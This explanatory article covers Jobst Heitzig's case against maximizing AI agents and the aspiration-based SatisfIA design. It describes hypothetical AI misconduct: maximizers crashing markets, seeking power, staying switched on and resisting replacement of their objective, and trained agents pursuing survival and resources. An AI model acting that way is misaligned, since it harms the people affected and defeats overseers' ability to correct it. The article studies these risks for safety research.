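# Jobst Heitzig's argument that maximizing agents are inherently unsafe

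## Maximizing agents and the doubts about them before 2023

Jobst Heitzig is a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). Since 2023 they have argued that nobody should build a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) agent to maximize an objective function, a rule that scores each possible outcome, with higher scores counting as better. The argument belongs to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It challenges how AI research and economics usually picture an ideal agent, as one that maximizes such a function. Heitzig objects that nobody can be sure the function is exactly right, and that a powerful agent could do great damage by maximizing one that is slightly wrong. Parts of this objection predate Heitzig's work, as do two proposals for agents that stop short of the maximum.

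Heitzig came to AI safety from outside the field. The CV in PIK's *Dr. Jobst Heitzig* (2026) lists a doctorate in mathematics from Hannover, some years at the German National Statistical Office and the development bank KfW, and research at PIK since 2010. Much of that research concerns cooperation. Heitzig has used game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to examine how countries might form climate coalitions and deter free-riders. They have also designed voting methods and worked on social choice, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into a joint decision. Someone with this background is unlikely to assume that a single number can represent what everybody wants. In a Future of Life Institute profile, *Jobst Heitzig*, they say they worked on climate and sustainability until 2023, then changed fields because they were frustrated by "the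 lack of collective action despite vast academic literature" and wanted a subject where their effort would make more difference. They also call AI safety the most urgent global problem because of "its all-or-nothing nature".

### The standard picture of an agent

The economist Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, set out the parts of the standard picture in order to criticize it. The agent has a set of possible actions. Each action can lead to one or more outcomes *s*, and the agent knows the probability *P*(*s* | *a*) that outcome *s* follows action *a*. An objective function *V* (Simon calls it a pay-off function) gives each outcome a number. The agent then works out the expected value of every action,

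EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s* | *a*) × *V*(*s*), summed over all outcomes *s*,

and takes the action for which this sum is largest.

Suppose a trading agent maximizes its expected profit in dollars. A cautious plan earns $100 for certain. A bold plan has a 20% chance of earning $1,000 and an 80% chance of losing $50. The agent chooses the bold plan because its expected profit is higher, at 0.2 × $1,000 − 0.8 × $50 = $160.

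AI researchers usually add time to this picture. Each action leads to a new state of the world, and the agent then acts again. To plan ahead, the agent needs a world model, an account of which states each action could lead to and with what probability. The objective function scores states, or whole histories of states, and the agent searches for the course of action with the highest expected score.

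An agent that chooses in this way is a maximizer. It starts from a function and searches for its highest point, and Heitzig and their collaborators insist in *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* (2024) that this search is essential to the definition. If the search were not required, every agent would be a maximizer, because an observer can always invent a function afterwards that the agent's behavior maximizes, for example by assigning 1 to the action the agent took and 0 to every other action.

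A maximizing agent searches for the best plan in the same way whatever its objective function includes or omits. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), illustrated the problem this can cause with a stock market example, in an abstract that appears in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). If a trading agent's objective function counts only winnings, a market crash matters only through its effect on those winnings. The agent will therefore choose a plan that causes a crash if that plan earns slightly more than the alternatives.

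### Goodhart's law and extreme actions

Designers can seldom specify everything they care about, so they use a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Neth's examples in *Against Proxy Optimization* are test scores for education, step counts for health, and gross domestic product for welfare. A proxy metric can be a good guide, but it tends to stop tracking the real aim once someone optimizes it hard. This tendency is called Goodhart's law. In the original wording, which Taylor quotes in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Neth imagines a university department that sets out to maximize its number of publications. Its research improves at first, but then its members run short of time, give up on originality, and publish many variations of the same paper, so the count keeps rising while the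 research gets worse.

A small model, which Neth adapts from work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in 2020, puts numbers on this. Suppose that people care about happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below zero, and that the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited: 2^*x* + 2^*y* may not exceed 20, so each further point of either good costs twice as much as the point before. The best attainable situation has about 3.32 of each, for a true value of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, however, so the designers tell the agent to maximize happiness alone. Starting from 3 of each, the agent could pass through these situations:

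| Happiness (the proxy metric) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The first step uses up spare resources and does good. After that, the agent can raise happiness only by taking resources from beauty, and each equal gain in happiness lowers beauty by more than the one before. The last quarter of a point of happiness lowers beauty by two points.

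The agent reduces beauty all the way to zero because any remaining beauty ties up resources that it could use to produce a little more happiness. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's more general point that a system that optimizes only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This is one reason to expect a maximizer to take extreme actions.

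Taylor's essay gives another. Suppose a metric is fairly accurate for ordinary actions and overrates actions by no more than one point on average. An action that comes up one time in a thousand could still be overrated by a thousand points, since it would add only 1,000 ÷ 1,000 = 1 to the average error. Someone who picks ordinary actions would rarely choose that action, but a maximizer would choose it because the error gives it the highest score.

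Maximizing a proxy metric is not always harmful. If the agent in Neth's example starts from 2 of each good, the true value rises from 4 to 4.25, and people end up slightly better off. In other cases, the same situation maximizes both the proxy metric and the true value. The amount of harm depends on what the metric omits, how far the omitted things can fall, and how good things were at the start.

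### Power-seeking

An agent may also do harm while pursuing its objective, whatever that is. Power-seeking means choosing actions that keep or increase the agent's own ability to bring about outcomes. It can arise without anything like ambition, even in a choice as simple as which way to go at a fork in the road.

Suppose an agent must choose between two roads and cannot turn back once it has chosen. The left road leads only to outcome A, while the right road leads to a junction from which the agent can go on to B, C or D. An onlooker does not know the agent's objective function and considers each of the four outcomes equally likely to be the one the agent ranks highest. A maximizer goes left only if it ranks A highest, which is one case in four. The onlooker can therefore predict, at odds of three to one, that the agent will go right, without knowing its objective. If the right road led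 to 99 outcomes, the odds would be 99 to one.

An agent that has been switched off can reach no other outcome, while a running agent can reach many, so a maximizer does better by staying on under most objective functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved general theorems to this effect in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They give the example of the video game Pac-Man, which ends when a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different situations, so staying alive is better under most objective functions, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

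The weak point is the assumption that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best. Designers do not choose objective functions at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who knew about the fork could write a function that ranks A first, and the maximizer would then go left. The theorems also describe perfectly optimal behavior in finite worlds, whereas the systems people train are rarely optimal. The fork therefore does not predict what a particular AI system will do, but it does suggest that a designer who wants a maximizer not to seek power has to choose from a minority of the possible objective functions. Turner and colleagues think such functions may be hard to specify.

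### Two ways to stop short of the maximum

Simon objected to the standard picture of maximizing because he thought it demanded calculations that people cannot perform, not because he was concerned about dangerous machines. He used chess as an example. In a middle-game position, a sequence of eight moves by each player allows about 10^24 legal variations. Players look for a move that leads to a clearly winning position instead of searching all of these for the best one, and Simon estimated that such a search could involve fewer than 100 variations.

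Satisficing is the general name for this approach of accepting any option that meets a fixed threshold. Simon's example is a person selling a house who considers $15,000 an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time. The seller turns down $14,000 and accepts $16,000, although a later buyer might have paid $25,000. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviewed more than sixty years of research and found that satisficing usually does worse than optimizing when the decision-maker knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing can do better than far more elaborate methods when some outcomes are impossible to foresee or the problem is too large to solve.

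Satisficing is flawed as a safety measure because a threshold defines what counts as enough but doesn't limit how the agent gets there. If a trading agent has to earn at least $1,000, a plan that earns a million by crashing the market also passes. MIRI raises the related objection that a satisficing agent might build a maximizer to do the work, since that is a very effective way to meet a threshold.

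Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015 to solve this problem. The agent starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, weighted by how likely a human is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected value and chooses at random from the top-ranked fraction.

Suppose that human traders use 100 plans equally often, and that the most profitable one crashes the market. A human trader picks that plan one time in 100, while a maximizer picks it every time. A quantilizer that works with the top 10% picks at random among the ten most profitable plans, so it chooses the plan that crashes the market one time in ten. No plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was among humans, so the expected harm is at most ten times what human traders would cause. In general, a quantilizer that uses the top fraction *q* multiplies expected harm by at most 1/*q*. This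 guarantee is attractive because it covers every kind of harm, including kinds the designers never thought of. It also makes the agent unlikely to hand its work to a maximizer, provided that humans in its position would hardly ever do so.

The guarantee, however, depends on the quality of the base distribution, and it weakens quickly when the agent decides more than once. If the agent makes two independent choices, each from the top 10%, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely as it was among humans. With ten choices, the factor is ten billion. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly in repeated games of this sort, and also where ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly. *Quantilization*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

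Both proposals weaken the search but keep the objective function. Simon's seller still measures offers in dollars, and Taylor's quantilizer still needs expected values to rank its actions. A few writers had gone further before 2023. Eckersley gave *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* the alternative title "why your AGI should not have a utility function". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is another name for an objective function.) Eckersley's reason was that some objectives are independent of one another and cannot be reduced to a single scale. Ethicists had already derived several impossibility theorems from this difficulty.

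In the *Informal introduction*, Heitzig and their collaborators describe the more usual view that an AI agent should maximize some function of the state or history of the world. This view tacitly assumes that there is a function that would make the agent behave morally if the agent maximized it. Making the agent safe then means finding that function and ensuring that the agent maximizes it. In 2023 Heitzig set out to question that assumption.

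## 2023: the case against maximizing any objective

Heitzig set out the argument in *My lab’s small AI safety agenda*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that they last revised in April 2024. The post explains why their research group, which had almost no funding for the purpose, had started to work on AI safety. Heitzig begins with five beliefs, which they call likely:

1. People do not want the world to end up in a state of very low welfare.
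2. A powerful AI agent can bring about such a state if it optimizes for an objective that does not match welfare almost perfectly.
3. AI systems can become powerful, either because somebody gives them power or because they are capable enough to gain it.
4. Highly capable AI agents will emerge soon enough.
5. Nobody can specify and formalize well enough what welfare means. Welfare theorists have tried for centuries and still disagree, and ordinary people disagree even more.

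So nobody can make sure that an AI agent optimizes for something close enough to welfare. It is also unclear whether people can keep AI systems from becoming powerful, or would even want to. Heitzig concludes that people must try to prevent any powerful AI agent from optimizing for any objective at all. Heitzig calls this conclusion "puzzling" and is left with the task of designing agents that do not optimize.

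The argument is precautionary. Heitzig believes only that a powerful optimizer *can* ruin the world, so his conclusion follows only for someone who thinks even a modest chance of this is too high. Many people would accept that. The step from welfare to safety is more doubtful, because an objective can be safe without capturing welfare. For example, an objective that is maximized when the agent does nothing has little to do with welfare and is harmless, though useless. The argument therefore also has to assume that any objective that makes a powerful agent useful leaves out something the agent could ruin.

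Heitzig considers giving up optimization necessary but not sufficient for AI safety, and added text to make this explicit after a commenter objected. In the revised post, Heitzig also warns that powerful agents can do a lot of harm without optimizing anything, and concludes that no agent, human or artificial, should acquire too much power.

The post also contains "Six Laws of Non-Optimizing", a nod to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. Each law gives way to those above it:

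1. Never try to optimize your behavior by any metric, and in particular never try to become as powerful as possible.
2. Do not cause suffering or other harm.
3. Prevent other agents from breaking the two laws above.
4. Do what the people with a stake in your behavior would collectively decide.
5. Cooperate with other agents.
6. Protect and improve yourself.

Ranking the ban on optimizing above the ban on harm fits the argument, because harm is as hard to formalize as welfare, and an agent that minimized some measure of harm would also be optimizing a proxy metric. Heitzig uses the laws as a rough guide to research and leaves most of their terms undefined, but defines "optimize" as looking for an exact or approximate, local or global, maximum or minimum of a given function. Merely improving a metric does not count as optimizing.

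That definition is very broad. One commenter thought it covered anything that uses mathematics to make decisions, and asked whether an AI system would have to refuse to find the cheapest flight from London to New York.

### Two conditions

In November 2023 Heitzig announced *SatisfIA*, a project to design agents whose goals are aspirations, meaning limits that the result must fall within. In the announcement, Heitzig calls maximizing an objective function "inherently unsafe" if the agent is powerful enough and nobody can be absolutely sure that the function is exactly right.

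The argument applies to powerful agents, such as one that could hack an airline's booking system to lower the price, but not to a program that only lists flights.

The certainty condition excludes very few agents in practice, because designers are hardly ever absolutely sure of anything. The argument's scope therefore depends mostly on how much power is "enough", which the announcement doesn't specify.

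In April 2024 Heitzig and their collaborators gave four reasons to doubt that anyone will find a safe objective function. There may be no moral truths that everybody could accept, in which case no function could capture them. If such truths exist, people may still not agree on them before powerful AI arrives, since they have already struggled to do so for a very long time. If people did agree, somebody would still have to turn the answer into a function that a computer can evaluate in a reasonable time. And that function might be too complicated for anybody to verify that the agent follows it.

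A designer would have to overcome all four difficulties, so any one of them could defeat the attempt. But some of them also arise for agents that don't maximize. Complicated instructions are still hard to verify, and people who disagree about values will also disagree about which limits to set. The difficulties count against maximizing in particular only if a mistake in a maximizer's objective does more damage than a similar mistake in a more modest goal.

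### Ten units and two goods

In a small example of this, an agent divides ten units of a resource between two goods, *x* and *y*. The true value of the result is √*x* + √*y*, so each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before. The designers cannot measure *y*, so they use *x* as the proxy metric.

| *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
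| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

An agent that maximizes *x* takes all ten units and ends with a true value of 3.16, the lowest possible when all the units are divided between *x* and *y*. Taking the last unit adds only 0.16 to the value from *x* and removes 1 from the value from *y*. An agent that aims to keep *x* between 4 and 6 gets at least about 4.45 if it leaves the other units to *y*. Both agents use the same faulty metric, but the maximizer loses far more true value as a result.

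The modest goal works only because the designers chose a sensible range. If they ask for *x* between 9 and 10, the true value is between 3.16 and 4. To choose better, they need at least a rough idea of how much *x* is too much, which they can't get from the proxy metric.

Suppose the designers instead give the agent √*x* + √*y* itself as its objective. The maximizer divides the units evenly and gets 4.47, the best possible result. An agent that stops short of maximizing can at most equal that. The argument is no reason to avoid maximizing here, because the objective is exactly right.

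One possible reply to Heitzig, that maximizing is safe if the goal is well specified, works only if "well specified" means "exactly right" and not just "precisely stated". "Maximize *x*" is precise, since nobody could dispute whether *x* is 9 or 10, yet it leads to the worst division. Heitzig also recommends goals that are "well-specified" in terms of proxy metrics, where the phrase can only mean precise. The rules of chess state precisely what counts as a win, and winning is also exactly the right goal for a program that can only move pieces. But for an agent that could threaten its opponent, the same goal leaves out nearly everything people care about.

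An objective does not always have to be exactly right. Suppose the designers include both goods but slightly undervalue *y*, so that the agent maximizes √*x* + 0.9√*y*. It then chooses about 5.52 of *x* and 4.48 of *y*, and the true value falls only trivially, from 4.472 to 4.466. The 2023 agenda attributes the danger to an objective that is not "almost perfectly aligned", which fits this case better than the stricter wording of the announcement. But as Taylor's argument about rare, overrated actions showed, a function can be nearly right on average and still be badly wrong about the one action that a maximizer picks.

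### Theorems about incomplete objectives

An example with ten units and two goods doesn't establish a general result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which leaving something out of the objective leads to disaster. In their model, the state of the world consists of several attributes. People want more of each, but increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designers give the agent a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the agent maximizes it.

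If this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its floor, for the same reason that beauty fell to zero in the earlier happiness and beauty example. The main theorem assumes compactness, which means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either bad or requires more resources than are available. Diminishing returns and rising resource requirements tend to produce compactness. Under this condition, for any level of true value, however low, maximizing the proxy eventually pushes true value to that level or below if the floor of some omitted attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that this guarantee fails without compactness.

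The example of happiness and beauty satisfies the condition. The true value is the sum of the two, and it ended at 4.25 when beauty could not fall below zero. If beauty can fall to −10, the agent pushes it there because that raises happiness from 4.25 to 4.32, and the true value drops to −5.68. If beauty can fall to −100, the true value drops to −95.68, and happiness rises by less than a further 0.01.

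Neth thinks compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak to explain actual harm, because the theorem shows only what would happen if a floor were deep enough, and real floors may not be. It is also too strong, because it excludes every value function with a limit to how bad things can get, and maximizing a proxy can clearly do harm even where such a limit exists.

Neth replaces it with Actual Balance, a condition on the starting point. The condition holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today, and every attainable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Under this condition, an agent that maximizes the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than they were at the start.

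In the ten-unit example, a world that starts with 5 of each good meets the condition, since the starting point is worth 4.47 and the best state without any *y* is worth 3.16. A world that starts with 1 of each and eight idle units doesn't meet it, because that world is worth only 2 and maximizing *x* improves it. The danger is therefore greatest for a world that already contains many good things that the objective omits. Neth thinks the actual world is at least somewhat like this. The result is only about where the process ends, not how soon things get worse.

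There are other models of the damage from misaligned optimization. Heitzig's project added two in July 2024, as an appendix to its series *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs*. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) asked how much information about human preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximize it.

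They define catastrophe by comparing two agents that know nothing about what people want. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and probably destroys most of what people value. A result is catastrophic if it is worse than some threshold between these two outcomes, so in this model incompetent agents are safe and the danger comes from competence.

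Marklund and colleagues proved that the number of bits of information in a safe objective must be at least

(1 / *p*) × *D*.

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. *D* measures how far the safety threshold lies above the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/*p* appears because any one safe outcome the designers describe may turn out to be unattainable, so the agent needs many alternatives. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an AI agent that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes of data, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

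The bound depends heavily on the assumed values. Suppose the best outcome scores 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, pursuing an arbitrary objective scores 0.001 (with an allowance for variation), and *p* is one in a million. *D* is then about 4 bits, so the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Designers could easily supply that much, although more might be needed because this is only a lower bound. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, as Marklund and colleagues expect them to be.

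Their theorem also assumes that the agent learns nothing about other outcomes when it learns the value of one. This is unrealistic, since anyone who learns that one blackout is bad can guess that the next one will be too. In a second version, the agent generalizes perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would still be very large, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together.

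These results support Heitzig's belief that a powerful optimizer with an imperfect objective can do enormous damage. They give less support to the conclusion that nobody should build one, because they concern an agent that optimizes a fixed objective very hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if an optimizer must hold constant every attribute the proxy omits, each gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. They also show that people can keep improving things if they can replace the proxy often enough and the optimizer wastes nothing and changes the world slowly. Marklund and colleagues proved that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than the harmless baseline even when its objective contains little information. Neth suggests maximizing a proxy only until things start to get worse.

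All of these remedies have drawbacks. An agent can hardly hold constant what nobody has told it about, and people may notice too late that things are getting worse. Replacing the proxy also requires an agent that allows the change, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, and the argument about power-seeking is a reason to doubt that a powerful maximizer would allow it. Heitzig's conclusion is more plausible as a response to these difficulties than as a consequence of the theorems.

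### Does every coherent agent maximize something?

Yonatan Cale, commenting on the 2023 agenda, doubted that a non-optimizing agent is a coherent idea, a point taken from videos by Robert Miles. Cale argued that if an agent refuses circular trades that lose it something each time and gain it nothing, it has a goal that a utility function can describe. Cale therefore thought it more useful to ask which function an agent maximizes than to say that it maximizes none. Cale also asked whether a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can, but pauses for one second in every hundred, would count as a non-optimizer.

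Heitzig agreed that an observer can always find a function that fits an agent's behavior, but called this a mathematical triviality. In Heitzig's view, an agent is a maximizer only if it chooses its actions by searching for a function's maximum. A program, or an agent that learned its behavior by a process other than optimization, can therefore behave exactly as some maximizer would without being one. Cale's paperclip machine is a maximizer by this standard because, whenever it is running, it searches for the actions that would produce the most paperclips.

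Two agents that behave identically do identical harm, however they choose their actions, but the objection still fails. The ten-unit agent that keeps *x* between 4 and 6 also "maximizes" a function, one that gives 1 to every result in the range and 0 to the rest, and this function does not push *x* or *y* to an extreme. Cale shows that every coherent agent can be described by some function, whereas Heitzig worries about agents that search for the maximum of a faulty proxy. Neth makes a similar point: an AI system with perfectly coherent preferences could still kill everyone, so we can infer very little about a system's safety from its coherence.

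Cale also warned against making AI safe merely by making it weak, since a useful system would have to be powerful. Heitzig replied that an agent can be strong without maximizing. They argued that the policy that is best by people's real values is usually not the one that maximizes the proxy. In the example of the ten units, the even split produces the most value but far less than the maximum *x*.

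### Mismatched goals and power

Seth Herd, another commenter, called maximization a "red herring". In Herd's view, the danger comes from any highly competent agent whose goals differ from people's. A world that is 10% paperclips and 90% other things nobody cares about is no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Power is also still useful to an agent that doesn't maximize, because it helps with almost any goal.

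Heitzig answered that people might survive if an agent turned a tenth of the world into paperclips, but not if it turned everything into them. This is right about an agent that leaves the other nine tenths alone, but in Herd's example the rest of the world is lost as well. Heitzig's answer about mismatched goals is stronger. People's goals conflict, so no AI system can have goals that match everybody's. Heitzig therefore treats mismatch as unavoidable and asks how to keep it from becoming a catastrophe. Herd agreed that some mismatch is unavoidable and moved closer to Heitzig's position, suggesting that the trouble with optimization comes largely from unbounded goals. Herd thought an agent with a goal of only a billion paperclips would be much less dangerous, although it might still eliminate humanity to be surer of reaching that number.

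Heitzig conceded that power would also help with other kinds of goals, but had yet to see a formal argument that non-maximizing agents would seek power as often as maximizers. The absence of such an argument does not show that they would seek it less. The answer may depend on how an agent chooses among acceptable outcomes, as the fork in the road illustrates. With only outcome A on the left and 99 others on the right, the odds that a maximizer goes right were 99 to one. Suppose instead that an agent is content with any of 50 outcomes, drawn at random from the 100. A is among them half of the time. If the agent tosses a coin whenever both roads lead to something acceptable, it goes left in a quarter of all cases, so the odds that it goes right fall to three to one. But if it picks one of its 50 acceptable outcomes at random and heads for that, it chooses A only once in a hundred cases, and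 the odds are 99 to one again.

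## 2024: an agent designed without maximization

Heitzig defines a maximizer by how it chooses its actions, so designing an agent that isn't one requires a rule that turns a goal into an action without searching for a maximum. The designer must then show what the rule does. In April 2024, Heitzig and a team of volunteers published working hypotheses for such a design and asked readers to accept them for the sake of argument.

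The main hypothesis is that a highly capable agent must never aim to maximize any function of the state or history of the world. This restriction is narrower than the 2023 law against optimizing by any metric. The agent may still maximize a function of its own choice probabilities, such as how random its choices are, because that function doesn't measure what happens in the world.

A further hypothesis is that people must hard-code the decision rule and keep it separate from the world model. The rule picks an action based on a goal and the world model's predictions. Learning may improve the predictions, but the rule must not emerge from training. This excludes any agent that consists of a single large neural network. Heitzig and collaborators acknowledged that systems based on language models lacked these separate parts.

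A different way to make an agent cautious is to let it maximize but subtract a penalty from its reward during training. Turner (2022) developed such a method in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. The agent is rewarded for completing its task and penalized for changing its ability to achieve various other goals, which can even be random. Agents trained this way behaved conservatively and still did their tasks well, first in small grid worlds and then in more complex simulations.

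An agent with a penalty still searches for the highest score. If a harmful shortcut earns four extra points and the penalty is only three, the agent takes the shortcut. Training also doesn't reveal the rule the finished network uses to choose. Turner describes a possible future in which agents rewarded for completing tasks end up pursuing survival and resources, because these had helped them during training. People can read a hard-coded rule and prove things about it, but they can't do this for the accompanying world model, which in practice the agent would have to learn.

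### From learning to planning

The project began by training agents. In October 2023 Clément Dumas, an intern whom Heitzig supervised, reported the first results in *Aspiration-based Q-Learning*. Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. Dumas wanted an agent that would harvest a given number of apples on average, neither more nor fewer.

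Dumas first gave the agent a fixed fraction between 0 and 1. At 0 it always took the action with the lowest expected reward, at 1 it took the action with the highest, and in between it aimed for an expected reward between those two. But nobody could tell in advance how much total reward a given fraction would produce. The total rose in proportion to the fraction when the agent chose repeatedly among slot machines, but followed a curve in a simulated boat race. A fraction below 1 might therefore still bring the agent close enough to maximizing that it would exploit flaws in the reward.

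Dumas then specified the total itself and had the agent update this target after every step. The results were promising with the slot machines but fell short in more complex settings. An agent with a target needs accurate estimates of how much each action will yield, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent only needs to identify the best action. Early in training, Dumas's agents underestimated how much reward they could get, so they started each episode with the most rewarding actions and overshot the target. They later learned to compensate by avoiding reward toward the end of the episode.

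Heitzig decided that these problems had more to do with learning than with aspirations, and switched to planning. The team assumed that the agent already had a good enough world model to calculate expected totals directly. This worked much better and let them study the decision rule separately from learning. It also postponed the problem Dumas had run into, since an agent in the real world still has to learn how much its actions will yield.

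### What an aspiration looks like

In *AISC project*, the 2023 announcement of SatisfIA, Heitzig gives the example of an AI butler that makes tea. The butler should prepare 100–150 ml at 70–80°C, take at most 10 minutes, use at most $1 worth of resources, and succeed with at least 95% probability. Heitzig rejects the alternative of asking for as much tea as possible, as fast and as cheaply as possible, with the highest possible probability.

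The upper limit of 150 ml matters because a kitchen full of tea would also meet the minimum of 100 ml. On its website, SatisfIA gives the larger example of a system that manages the climate and has to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering the world's gross domestic product. There are usually many ways to stay within such limits, and Heitzig wants the agent to pick a safe one.

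### Meeting a target step by step

Heitzig and their collaborators described the simplest version of the decision rule in *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* (2024). It deals with a single metric, such as the number of apples in the house, and the goal is to make the expected total equal a given number. At each step, the agent does the following:

1. It uses the world model to find the feasible range of each action, from the lowest to the highest expected total it could still reach after taking that action.
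2. It sets a target for each action. This is the current target if that lies within the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of the range.
3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current target and one whose target is no lower.
4. It chooses between these two at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current target.
5. It takes the action, sees what state results, and sets its new target at the same relative position within the feasible range of that state.

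Suppose the agent should bring home 6 apples on average. The market would yield 7 to 9 apples, and a neighbor's tree 2 to 5. Neither can yield 6, so the agent would aim for 7 at the market or 5 at the tree. It must choose the market with probability (6 − 5) / (7 − 5) = 1/2, which makes the expected total 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.

Another option is a farm where the agent can expect 4 to 10 apples, depending on what it does there. The target of 6 is one third of the way up this range, so an agent that considers the farm can go there for certain. Half the time the harvest is poor and the agent can get 0 to 6 apples. Otherwise the harvest is good and it can get 8 to 14, because the smallest crate holds 8. The agent keeps its target one third of the way up the new range, at 2 apples after a poor harvest and 10 after a good one, which still averages 6. If it had insisted on 6, it would have failed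 after a good harvest.

Because every step preserves the average, the whole sequence does too. Heitzig and their collaborators proved that the expected total equals the target if the world model is correct and the target was within the feasible range at the start.

This guarantee applies only to the average and does not ensure safety. An agent could also meet any feasible target by tossing a weighted coin once, at the start, to decide whether to maximize or minimize the metric. In the post's example, an agent using this method to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The step-by-step rule is meant to favor intermediate actions instead.

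### Does computing a maximum break the rule?

To find the top of a feasible range, the agent has to compute the policy (a rule for what to do in every state) that maximizes the metric. This is the search that Heitzig objects to, and the agent runs a second one to find the minimum. Computing these policies does not in itself break the rule, because the project defines a maximizer as an agent that also carries out the action it finds. This agent uses the two policies as reference points for what is possible.

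Sometimes, however, it follows one of them. An agent that goes to the market with a target of 7 is at the bottom of the market's range. Because it keeps the same relative position, it will try to get as few apples as possible from then on. If it goes to the tree with a target of 5, it will try to get as many as possible. The post acknowledges that the agent then behaves just like a minimizer or a maximizer, and in these cases it does break the rule.

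One remedy in the post is to calculate the ranges from two more moderate policies. Suppose these give a range of 7.5 to 8.5 apples for the market and 3 to 4.5 for the tree. The agent then aims for 7.5 or 4.5, again with equal probability, and no longer has to follow the extreme policies. But the narrower ranges exclude some targets that the agent could have met.

### Several metrics at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024), which Heitzig co-wrote, extended the method to goals with several metrics, such as the volume, temperature, time and cost of making tea. The goal becomes a region of acceptable combinations, such as a total of ten apples and oranges for at most one euro each. With two metrics, the agent uses three reference policies, whose expected totals form the corners of a triangle, and keeps its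 targets inside the triangle. With *d* metrics, it needs *d* + 1 reference policies. Each comes from searching for the best action in some direction, such as toward more apples and lower cost, so these policies can be extreme too.

Dima and colleagues proved that the expected totals fall within the region if the goal is attainable and the world model is correct. The proof also assumes that the world has a finite number of states and never returns to one it has left. The computation stays manageable. For example, the amount needed for the initial preparation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states.

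Here too, the guarantee applies to averages. A butler that makes 250 ml of tea half the time and none the other half averages 125 ml, which is within the limits. To rule this out, the designers can add a metric that equals 1 if the tea meets all the limits and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of success, so they can require that probability to be at least 0.95.

The paper's numerical tests measured how long it takes to find suitable reference policies. Dima and colleagues generated 1,000 random worlds for each number of metrics *d* from one to eight. Each world had ten time steps, with two actions in every state and two possible results of every action. The average number of search iterations was always below 2*d* + 1, which is 17 for eight metrics. This suggests that the search is fast, but the tests did not measure whether the resulting agents were safe.

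### Choosing safely among acceptable actions

The proofs hold for many different choices of actions, so the agent can use safety criteria to choose among them. Dima and colleagues connect one criterion, "disordering potential", most closely with power-seeking. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried. If chance plays no part, it is the natural logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about. At the fork, where the left road leads only to A and the right road to B, C or D, the left road scores log 1 = 0 and the right road log 3 ≈ 1.10. The criterion therefore counts the right road as riskier without any information about which outcomes people want. Another criterion measures how far the agent departs from a default policy, such as one learned by watching people do similar tasks.

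A safety criterion can be as incomplete as any other proxy metric, so Dima and colleagues advise against always taking the action with the lowest risk score. Their agent chooses an action with a probability proportional to

exp(−*β* × risk score),

where a larger *β* makes risky actions rarer. If *β* is 1 and both roads would meet the goal, the weights are 1 for the left road and 1/3 for the right, and the agent goes left three times out of four.

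Good criteria are hard to find. Heitzig and their collaborators tested some simple ones on an agent that had a week to collect 14 apples and could harvest at most six a day. The first was meant to keep the agent's targets away from the ends of the feasible range, but an agent that minimized it harvested six apples on each of the first two days. The second was meant to keep the daily harvest moderate, but it made the agent do nothing for four days and then have to harvest six apples on each of the last two. The team attributed these results to both criteria looking only one step ahead. Disordering potential takes later steps into account, but nobody had yet tested whether it makes an agent safer.

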